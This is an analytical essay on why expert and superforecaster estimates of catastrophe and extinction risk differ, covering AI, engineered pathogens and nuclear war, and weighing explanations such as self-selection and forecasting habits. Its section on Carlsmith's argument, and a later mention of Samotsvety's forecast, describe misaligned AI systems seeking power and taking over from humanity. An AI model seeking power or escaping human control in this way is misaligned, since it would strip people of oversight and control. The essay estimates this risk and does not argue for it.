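For AI, the implied chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction is 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. Those figures are fairly close, so most of the disagreement about AI risk is over whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The groups disagreed less about whether advanced AI would arrive than about what would follow. Experts gave a median date of 2046 for a system that meets a long list of demanding capabilities, and superforecasters gave 2060. But AI experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more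 than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters put it at 2% or 3%. Karger thinks this difference helps explain the disagreement about risk, since superforecasters seem to have expected society to absorb the technology gradually and with regulation.

Engineered pathogens show the opposite pattern. Nearly all of the hundredfold gap between the two groups' extinction forecasts comes from how likely they thought a catastrophe was to become an extinction, meaning fewer than 5,000 survivors. Their forecasts imply a chance of about 1% for superforecasters and 33% for experts. The groups differed by less than a factor of four on whether an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity, and by even less on whether one would kill more than 1%, which superforecasters put at 4% and experts at 10.25%.

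The experts' answers on smaller events make this harder to interpret. Williams reports that they expected slightly fewer deadly laboratory escapes by 2050 than superforecasters did (0.5 against 0.68). The experts' median forecast for biological attacks with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050 was zero, while the superforecasters' medians added up to about 0.19. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular pathways. The experts may also have been thinking of a route the questions didn't cover, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. The later deadline for extinction could also explain some of the mismatch if experts expected the worst technology to arrive after 2050.

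### When the choice of group decides the answer

The gap on engineered pathogens matters a great deal in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024). Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asks whether faster science is still good if biology will soon allow small groups to create viruses deadlier than any in nature. The model compares the world as it is with one in which science pauses for a year. The pause leaves people somewhat poorer and less healthy in the future, but it delays the start of the dangerous period by a year.

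If engineered pandemics could kill many people but not end civilization, both groups' forecasts support faster science. Faster science would do more harm than good only if the dangerous period raised each person's annual chance of dying by more than roughly 0.13 to 0.15 percentage points. Clancy derives an increase of 0.0021 points from the superforecasters' answers and 0.0385 from the experts'. The experts' figure is 18 times as high but still well below the threshold.

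Extinction is different because it also destroys whatever future humanity would have had. Clancy estimates the annual extinction risk during the dangerous period at 0.00016% using the superforecasters' answers and 0.02286% using the experts', a 143-fold difference. This difference is larger than the hundredfold gap in the table because Clancy converted forecasts for 2100 into annual risks, which required assumptions about when the danger begins and how long it lasts.

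The next step is to ask how valuable the long-run future would have to be for a pause to be the better choice. For risks this small, Clancy's formula comes to approximately

break-even value of the future ≈ net benefit of a year of science ÷ added annual risk of extinction

Both the value and the benefit are measured in years of the present world's total wellbeing. In the more realistic of Clancy's two health models, a year of science is worth about 0.03 of such a year on the superforecasters' figures. Dividing by 0.0000016 gives a break-even value of about 19,000 years. On the experts' figures, the benefit is about 0.022 and the break-even value is 95 years. (The simpler health model gives break-even values of 91,000 and 472 years.) Someone who values humanity's long-run future at 1,000 years of life as it is now should want to pause science if the experts are right and to speed it up if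 the superforecasters are. The experts' side of this comparison depends on the answers of the seven people who took the second survey.

### Clancy's reasons for preferring the superforecasters

Clancy thinks there is about a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. Clancy then allows for the possibilities that the dangerous discoveries already exist and that faster science would also bring better defences, and estimates a chance of about 6% that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction.

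Part of the case comes from reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' answers. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst-scoring fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy infers that people with lower estimates probably understood their opponents' arguments better. However, Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and that they were no better at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another.

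That can't explain why experts with low estimates also did better than other experts. A simpler possible explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. When most answers are low, an expert who says 30% and assumes others agree will be far off about their answers, while one who says 1% will come close without understanding anybody's arguments. In their 2025 paper, Karger and colleagues did find that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it.

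Clancy also suspects that the experts are pessimistic in general. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that asteroids, volcanoes or other non-human causes would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. AI has little to do with asteroids, so temperament may be affecting both answers. Clancy thinks it more likely to distort the experts' figures, because pessimists have a reason to study catastrophes, whereas forecasting tournaments have no special appeal for optimists and penalise them when they are wrong. Temperament is a plausible explanation for differences between individuals, but Karger's finding on non-human causes of extinction counts against it as an explanation for the gap between the groups. If the experts were gloomier by temperament, their median should have been higher there too.

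The remaining argument is about track records, and Clancy admits that the evidence is scant. In a study of economic development programs, superforecasters and academics were about equally accurate in their best guesses of the effects two to nine years later, though superforecasters were better at giving a range. Clancy also cites a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, in which futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chances of biological attacks by various groups from 2013 to 2022. The midpoints of their estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and apparently only one took place. But if attacks are independent, an expected 2.75 would produce one or none about 24% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the experts exaggerated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate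 overall on the 38 short-run XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

Biorisk experts may know of dangers that generalists have never heard of, which is a reason to question Clancy's preference for the superforecasters' estimates. Clancy replies that the superforecasters gave their final answers after hearing the experts' arguments. That is a good reply for most of the tournament's questions, but FRI deliberately kept the one that matters most for Clancy's result, extinction from engineered pathogens, out of the discussions. The teams debated only the milder question of a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity. Between the first survey and the second, the superforecasters cut their estimate of the extinction risk from engineered pathogens by about a factor of ten while the experts raised theirs slightly, so the groups finished further apart than they had started.

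## Do other studies and other comparison groups find the same gap?

The XPT was a single tournament, and some of its most striking figures come from very few people. In later studies, other participants answered related questions. Superforecasters again gave much lower estimates than experts for nuclear war, and much lower estimates than a leading specialist for an existential catastrophe caused by AI. For smaller disasters involving AI or biology, the two groups' estimates have been close, and superforecasters were more worried than experts about one of them.

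### Nuclear war

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. Members of the US public, whom FRI had originally recruited through Facebook advertisements, said 10%.

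The team emailed 514 experts and also advertised through professional networks. Of the 239 people who registered interest, 171 met the requirement of five years in the field, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. The team also asked experts to nominate two people who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree, which gives some protection against a sample of like-minded colleagues. The median expert spent about 7.5 hours on the study's two surveys and the median superforecaster about 13. The XPT's 50 hours may have put off the busiest and most worried experts. These shorter surveys were less likely to do that, and the gap still appeared.

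In the XPT, nuclear experts had put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 3.4%, and superforecasters had put it at 1.8%. The ratio between the groups therefore rose from about two in 2022 to five in 2024, but this doesn't show that they moved apart, because the questions differed. The 2024 question had a threshold of 10 million deaths instead of about 800 million, which made the event much more likely even though the deadline was five years earlier. The experts' median rose, as it should have, but the superforecasters' fell from 1.8% to 1%. FRI may have recruited more sceptical superforecasters the second time, or superforecasters in general may have become less worried. Either way, the two samples of superforecasters differed by almost as much as superforecasters and experts had in 2022, so the superforecasters' median is not a fixed standard for judging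 experts' forecasts.

According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, uncertainty about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, was a major reason why XPT participants disagreed about extinction. Disagreement about nuclear winter can't explain the new gap, because a war could kill 10 million people without affecting the climate.

The superforecasters in the 2024 study also gave lower probabilities than the experts did to the adoption of safety measures. They saw a 10% chance that nuclear-armed states would set up a shared crisis communications network within three years, while the experts saw a 15% chance. For reviews of safeguards against accidental launches, the figures were 7% and 15%. The superforecasters also expected the network to reduce risk less if it were built, by 15% compared with the experts' 25%. These answers look more like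 a general expectation that things will stay as they are than just a relaxed view of danger, which would give the superforecasters no reason to doubt the remedies.

Lacking specialist knowledge does not seem to lower estimates by itself. Williams and colleagues recount a 1997 survey from Tetlock's early research in which 11 nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat by 2047 at 29%, while 23 non-experts put it at 30%. The samples were tiny and the use of even a single bomb would have counted, but the public's 10% estimate in the newer study also suggests that lack of expertise does not explain low estimates. Superforecasters' estimates are probably lower more because of how they forecast, or who becomes a superforecaster, than because of what they don't know about nuclear weapons.

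### Carlsmith's argument, one premise at a time

A review that Good Judgment Inc organised in 2022 and 2023 shows in the most detail where superforecasters disagree with someone who is worried about AI. The superforecasters reviewed a report by Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, on whether power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe. Open Philanthropy paid $231,000 for the review. The superforecasters, some of whom were also AI experts, first worked alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform and updated their forecasts in May 2023.

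Carlsmith's report breaks the danger into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying the six probabilities gives the chance of catastrophe by 2070. The table's figures come from Carlsmith's account of the review, *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
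| By 2070, people can build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that behave as intended are much harder to build than flawed ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some flawed systems seek power and do at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
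| The problem grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, estimated as a whole | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, whose probabilities multiply to 42% on their figures and 21% on his. The last three multiply to 0.5% and 25%. The superforecasters thus thought it twice as likely that the world would have strong reasons to build AI systems it could not easily make safe, but about fifty times less likely that this would then end in existential catastrophe. Most of that fiftyfold difference comes from the fifth premise. The superforecasters seem to have expected people to notice the damage and stop it from spreading, much as they had expected in the XPT that society would absorb AI gradually.

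Carlsmith regards the sixth premise as largely a matter of ethics because it concerns how bad a permanent loss of human power would be, not whether it will happen. Without that premise, Carlsmith's figures give 5.4% and the superforecasters' give 0.5%, still a tenfold difference.

The superforecasters' answers also depended on how they were asked. Multiplying their six medians gives about 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%. This fivefold difference is as large as the one between their 1% and Carlsmith's 5%. The medians for the premises don't have to multiply to the overall median, and people may find it hard to imagine that every earlier premise has already come true. Separately, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe by 2200 from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) if AGI arrived by 2070, which they thought 40% likely. Those answers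 imply a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200. The later deadline could explain the higher figure, but someone quoting "the superforecasters' estimate" of AI risk could pick any of these numbers.

Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' estimates, because few of their written arguments seemed persuasive and it was unclear how far to trust their record on long-term questions. But Carlsmith accepted that their lower numbers had to weaken the case for worry at least a little, since higher ones would have strengthened it.

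The review compared a group with one person, so the gap it found depends partly on who that person was. Carlsmith's 5% is moderate among people who worry about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a study of 22 people chosen for their opposing views, the concerned side put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%.

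### The expert panel on AI

FRI's largest comparison on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the same people answer new questions every month or so. The working paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions.

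The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that experts and superforecasters differed little in the first three waves of LEAP, and that where they did differ, experts usually expected faster progress. This had changed by 2026. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the public said 2037. In the XPT, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. The two questions describe very different levels of ability, so comparing the answers doesn't show how far either group moved, but it is no longer safe to assume that superforecasters worry less about AI because they expect it later.

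In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, superforecasters gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Experts said 62% and the public said 35%. Among both experts and superforecasters, the median forecast was a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2035. The public was the least worried of the three groups about this risk but the most worried about nuclear war, so the gap between the public and either experts or superforecasters varies by subject.

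The same wave asked about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of a tenth of humanity. FRI's announcement gives only the experts' medians for this question, so it doesn't show whether the two groups' forecasts have moved closer since 2022. The table compares the experts' figures from LEAP with those from the XPT. The LEAP figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), and the XPT figures come from Hadshar.

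| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

For 2050 and 2100, the forecasts of LEAP's experts fall about midway, in ratio terms, between those of the XPT's superforecasters and its AI experts. LEAP's experts put the chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 10%, close to the 9% from the XPT's superforecasters and half the 20% from its experts. AI advanced enormously between the two studies, so reassuring news is unlikely to explain why LEAP's experts gave lower figures than the XPT's. Recruitment is a more plausible cause. FRI found some of the XPT's experts through organisations that work on existential risk, while LEAP includes many economists and others whose careers don't depend on the subject. FRI's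 choice of experts may therefore explain part of the gap in 2022.

LEAP's experts also estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. Their median was 2% if progress was slow and AI remained a capable assistant. It was 10% if progress was rapid and AI matched or surpassed the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These figures are close to those given by the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts, respectively, so a disagreement about speed alone could have produced a gap about as large as the one in 2022. If it did, the superforecasters' estimates should have risen now that they expect fast progress too. If their estimates stayed low, the groups must disagree about what happens after powerful AI arrives, as they did over Carlsmith's later premises.

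### Epidemics that people cause

In 2025 FRI asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely it was that someone would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a median of 0.3% among the experts. It rose to 1.5% if large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) gained several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

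Experts and superforecasters have been relatively close in their forecasts of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. In the XPT, the two groups differed a hundredfold on the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens, but they were already much closer on smaller outbreaks. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths is smaller still, so agreement about it is not evidence that the groups now agree about extinction.

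Forecasters did move closer together in a follow-up study. Active Site, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial of whether LLMs helped novices do molecular biology in a laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved into a noticeably narrower range after they learned the trial's results and saw one another's forecasts. In the XPT, by contrast, four months of argument had barely changed anyone's mind. The trial's results may have persuaded people where arguments had not, but FRI supplied the results and the other forecasts together, so seeing the forecasts could also explain the change. People who see that they are far from everyone else often move towards the middle whatever the evidence.

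None of these studies repeated the XPT's extinction questions, and none cleanly measures how the gap has changed since 2022. The gap on nuclear risk grew, but the question was different and the superforecasters' estimates were oddly lower. On AI, the two groups' forecasts have moved closer on the pace of progress and on smaller disasters. Comparing their forecasts on extinction would require asking both groups the 2022 questions again, preferably with some of the same people.

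### AI models as a third group

Since September 2026, FRI has also published forecasts by AI models on a public dashboard, the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, which estimates the chance of catastrophes and smaller disasters. FRI uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on an AI capability index run by the research group Epoch AI, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Every week, each model runs its own web searches and submits probabilities with a short rationale and a list of its main sources (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). The headline figure is the median of the four models' forecasts.

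On 10 September 2026, the models' forecasts for an AI-caused catastrophe were 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Their forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 19%. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that these figures are higher than those of LEAP's experts. These figures are nearly the same as the XPT experts' figures from 2022.

AIRO also links its risk estimates to AI progress. Each model predicts the top score on Epoch's index six months ahead, then gives its risk estimates again, assuming progress reaches the top quarter of its forecast. In September, the estimated risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high under that assumption.

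### Do the models forecast as well as superforecasters?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) takes these estimates seriously mainly because of ForecastBench, its test of how well AI systems forecast events that have not yet happened. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which FRI published in July 2026, found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, built by the company Cassi AI, combines several models and ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions. A test of whether this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, so the results are quite compatible with equal skill, but also with a modest lead for either side.

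The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that they worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas discussion and updating are central to how superforecasters normally work. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in this objection, but the Good Judgment Project's own experiments found that teams beat individuals. FRI lists the age of the forecasts among its caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

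Another weakness of the market questions as a test is that participants see the market's price before they answer, so a forecaster can do well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 entries on ForecastBench had done significantly worse than the price they were shown. After allowing for the number of entries tested, none had reliably beaten it, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. FRI tests ForecastBench's own baseline models both ways, and they scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 50. These models lack the search tools that Cassi's system uses, so the comparison doesn't show that the leading systems depend on the price as heavily.

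The forecasting site Metaculus runs a second set of contests, in which people and AI systems compete in the same season, so the human baseline is not out of date. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Together with the ForecastBench results, this is good evidence that the best AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months.

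### Does a model avoid self-selection?

Expert surveys can be skewed by people who chose their field because they fear extinction and by people who decline to respond. The first problem doesn't arise with language models, and the second rarely does. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked general-purpose models how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, a question taken from the large survey of AI researchers. The requests, made in November 2026, produced usable answers 96.7% of the time, a far higher rate than the survey had achieved with researchers.

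Language models learn from what people have written, and the people who write at length about extinction through AI are mostly those who take it seriously. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible might write only a paragraph about it. A model could therefore inherit this selection effect from its training data, even though it never chose to work on the subject.

Kauk's results fit this explanation. The median answer from the 241 models was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question, the median was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Answers from more recently released models were closer together, and letting models reason for longer hardly changed their best estimates. Surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources appeared in 18% of the models' explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers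 are unlikely to be independent judgments and probably reflect published opinion and the training that developers use to shape how models respond.

But more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. More capable models may be better at recognizing the danger or at recalling what worried experts have written, or companies may train their best models differently. Whatever the reason, AIRO uses only the most capable models, so it may be drawing on the higher end of the range.

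AIRO's models can look up human estimates, including those from LEAP and the XPT, when making their own. AIRO's close match with the XPT's experts could therefore reflect coincidence, independent judgment or partial copying, and we can't tell which from the headline numbers. As a better test, Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether they still produce similar figures. Until someone does that, a model is a poor substitute for a randomly chosen, well-informed expert, whose answer would show how much selection matters.

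### From ordinary questions to catastrophes

Even a model free of inherited opinion would need its forecasting skill to extend to events unlike any it has been tested on. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considers judgment generally weaker in AI than in people, despite being optimistic about AI forecasting and working with a company that sells it. Models have a huge advantage when the relevant records exist. In half an hour, a model can do research that would take de Neufville a week, and it can base nearly every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. On one question, an AI agent read Amharic election results from official Ethiopian documents. Human extinction has no past cases to search, so a model forecasting it has to rely more on judgment.

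The estimates suggest that skill on short-run questions doesn't determine what a forecaster will say about long-run risk. AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench, yet AIRO's figure for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 is almost six times what the XPT's superforecasters gave. Some of that gap may reflect the four years of AI progress between the two estimates, and superforecasters might give a higher figure today. But the estimates from AIRO's models also differ when the models answer in the same week with the same web access. For 2050, they ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, the same fivefold difference as between superforecasters and experts on nuclear war.

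## Does the gap show that experts are self-selected?

The XPT's experts gave higher estimates than its superforecasters, as we would expect if the experts had entered their field because they feared extinction. But the gap could also come from how FRI recruited participants, what experts know, how superforecasters forecast, or how people use very small numbers. These explanations predict different results, so researchers can test them to a limited extent without knowing the true risk.

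| Possible cause | How it would produce the gap | What else should then be true |
|---|---|---|
| Selection into the field | People who already fear a risk go to work on it | Future experts were more worried than others before they had any training |
| Selection into the study | More worried experts are likelier to sign up, or to stay | Recruiting experts in another way changes their estimates |
| Knowledge | Experts know of dangers that generalists don't | The gap is widest on an expert's own subject and narrows as generalists learn about it |
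| Forecasting habits | Superforecasters start from base rates and expect little change | The gap closes where a good base rate exists, and superforecasters also doubt unusual good news |
| Use of the number scale | Some people rarely go below 1%, while others will write 0.001% | Experts' figures are higher by about the same factor for every rare event |

Experts select themselves twice, first by entering the field and then by joining the study. Better recruiting can correct for who joins the study but not for who enters the field, because even a survey that reached every biosecurity researcher in the world would reach only people who had chosen biosecurity.

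### Who the XPT's experts were

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, about 42% of the experts in the XPT and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many people in it consider extinction risk a top priority. In the previous year, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk.

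FRI's advertising probably contributed to self-selection. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a call for participants on the Effective Altruism Forum, invited readers to express interest by answering questions about their views on existential risk. The likely result, as Sempere wrote in a 2025 comment on the forum post *Is It So Much to Ask*, is that people who are more interested in existential risk are more likely to take part in forecasts about it.

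The 42% may include experts who were persuaded at a meetup as well as those who arrived with their minds made up. Suppose two biologists both went to a meetup and now worry about engineered pandemics. One was already worried and went to find like-minded people. The other went to hear about malaria nets, sat through a talk on pandemics and found the evidence convincing. Attendance is a sign of self-selection only for the first biologist, but both would give the same answer to a questionnaire that asks only whether they attended.

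For the same reason, researchers can't simply adjust for meetup attendance. Suppose that experts who had never been to a meetup gave the same estimates as superforecasters. The other experts' prior worry might then explain the whole gap. But people might also learn about the dangers at meetups, in which case the adjustment would remove the experts' knowledge along with any bias.

The figures on working hours are ambiguous too, since people who are worried put in more hours and also learn from them. But 56% of the experts had not passed 200 hours, which is less than four hours a week over a year, so most of the XPT's experts did not spend their working lives on extinction. Many of them were presumably AI researchers, climate scientists and others whose ordinary work doesn't count as work on existential risk.

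Meetup attendance could still account for the whole gap. Suppose that 42 of 100 experts have attended and give higher estimates than anyone else, while the other 58 answer just as superforecasters do. The median expert is then about the 50th-lowest of the 58, and gives the same answer as a superforecaster at roughly the 86th percentile. That answer might be far above the superforecasters' median, because superforecasters disagreed widely. On extinction from AI by 2030, their first answers ranged from 0% to 21.9%, according to a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, and their median was 0.0001%. The assumptions about the 42 attenders are extreme, but the attendance figures don't rule them out.

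Nuclear war is harder to explain this way. Toby Ord, who helped found the effective altruism movement, put the existential risk from nuclear war over about a century at 0.1%, according to Hadshar. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction from nuclear war, 0.074%, is close to Ord's, while the nuclear specialists' estimate, 0.55%, is more than five times Ord's. The specialists can't have arrived at their figure by adopting Ord's, which should be higher than theirs because it covers a longer period and a broader range of outcomes.

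The later studies also suggest that the way experts are recruited affects the gap more for AI than for nuclear war. The gap persisted among the nuclear specialists FRI recruited through professional contacts, but LEAP's broader panel was much less worried about AI than the XPT's specialists had been.

### Who dropped out

About 51% of the XPT's experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Dropout as high as the experts' could make a median meaningless, because the missing people are the majority and their views could put the full group's median anywhere. If 19 of 100 superforecasters leave, the median of the full 100 must still lie between the 38th and 62nd percentiles of those who remain, whatever the missing people thought.

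A commenter on FRI's announcement suggested that the experts who stayed were unusual. Superforecasters are used to tournaments, but it is odd for an expert to spend dozens of hours debating extinction risk with strangers. Those who persisted might be especially open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that humanity could soon die out.

Figures in Hadshar allow a partial check, and they show that in both groups the people who stayed to the end were less worried about extinction from AI than the group as a whole. The main medians for this risk include 88 of the 89 superforecasters and 29 of the 32 AI specialists, so most of the people who dropped out must have given a forecast first. Fewer took a survey after the tournament. Among the superforecasters who did, the median tournament forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the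 AI specialists who did, it was 2%, compared with 3% for all AI specialists. The ratio between the groups hardly changed. The check covers only people who had already joined, so it can't show whether they were more worried than colleagues who never applied.

### Experts outside their own subject

In a survey after the tournament, experts on nuclear war, disease and climate gave a higher chance of AGI by 2070 than AI specialists did. If technical knowledge explained why AI specialists expect powerful AI sooner than superforecasters do, these other experts should have answered more like superforecasters. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave a 13% chance, AI specialists gave 20%, and all 59 experts together, including the AI specialists, gave 25%. These are medians, and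 a combined median can't lie outside the medians of the groups that make it up, so the 36 experts from other fields must have had a median of at least 25%.

Something besides technical knowledge of AI therefore seems to unite the experts, perhaps an outlook they bring to the study of catastrophes, or the books and colleagues they share. Knowledge could still be the explanation, though. The other experts included specialists in long-run risks generally, who probably follow AI closely, and FRI had put experts from every field on the same teams, where they could learn from the AI specialists. But superforecasters could hear the same arguments once the teams merged, and they still gave 13%.

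*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI researchers who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This could be because learning about AI safety makes people worry. But researchers who aren't worried also have little reason to read about AI safety, so their lack of concern may be why they know little about it.

Better evidence comes from what happens when sceptics study the subject. In the adversarial collaboration between people worried about AI and sceptics, nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, yet the two sides barely converged. Eighty hours is long enough to learn any single decisive fact that the specialists knew and could explain, though it is no substitute for a career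 in the field.

### People who worry about everything

In the XPT, participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons, and the Forecasting Research Institute describes the correlation as high. Specialist knowledge can't easily explain this, since studying machine learning doesn't teach someone whether India and Pakistan will go to war.

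Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is, for example in whether they expect regulators to respond well to new dangers. If people form such views early, and the views draw them to study catastrophes, then self-selection explains the correlation between their estimates of different risks. But people could also become more pessimistic through their work. The risks are also connected, so someone who expects AI to help terrorists design pathogens should raise their estimates of both AI risk and pathogen risk.

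The correlation could also arise because some people rarely write anything below 1%, and so give high answers about every rare event. This might well explain differences between individuals, but it explains the gap between the groups less well. If experts simply wrote larger numbers, their medians should exceed the superforecasters' by a similar factor for every risk. For extinction, the factor ranged from about 1 for asteroids and other non-human causes to about 100 for engineered pathogens. However, anyone can look up published frequencies for asteroid impacts, so a habit of writing large numbers might appear only for risks without such figures.

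Forecasting habits fit this pattern better than self-selection does, because people who rely on base rates should agree with experts about asteroids and give lower probabilities than experts for events that have never happened. The same habits would explain why superforecasters in the 2024 nuclear study also doubted that governments would adopt new safety measures.

But such habits are distinct from forecasting skill. If skill led people to low estimates, the most accurate participants should have been the least worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between accuracy on the XPT's short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk.

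Experienced forecasters don't always give low figures either. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, put the chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100 at 25%, provided no other catastrophe came first. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary guessed that Samotsvety's members had thought about the question for longer and knew more about the technology than the superforecasters. If so, their estimate is some evidence that knowledge helps explain why experts give higher figures. A takeover need not kill anyone, so the 25% isn't directly comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, but the definitions probably don't account for the whole difference. Superforecasters may also be self-selected, and their low estimates may partly reflect who joins.

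### Extreme forecasts about the distant future

Karger and colleagues (2025) propose a psychological explanation. Ideal reasoners who exchanged evidence for four months should have moved closer to agreement, but the XPT's participants did not. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when it would take longer for events to prove them wrong.

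Two findings fit this account of motivated reasoning. The strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk would be. On this account, people are careful about a question that closes in two years because a bad miss would be embarrassing, but they have little such reason to be careful about 2100.

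Careful and sincere forecasters could produce the same pattern of short-run and long-run answers. Suppose one person expects a measure of AI ability to grow by 20% a year and another expects 40%. Their forecasts differ by a factor of 1.4 after two years, which looks like ordinary disagreement, but by a factor of about 22 after 20 years. People who think AI becomes dangerous only beyond a certain level of ability would also agree with everyone else about next year.

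The adversarial collaboration offers some support for this more charitable reading. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might settle the dispute, but it expected one of the best to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. If events by 2030 reveal so little about the risk by 2100, people can disagree sharply about that risk while largely agreeing about the next few years.

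Overestimating other people's forecasts may also have an innocent explanation. Strong believers may have assumed that others agreed with them, or expected the arguments for AI risk to persuade more people.

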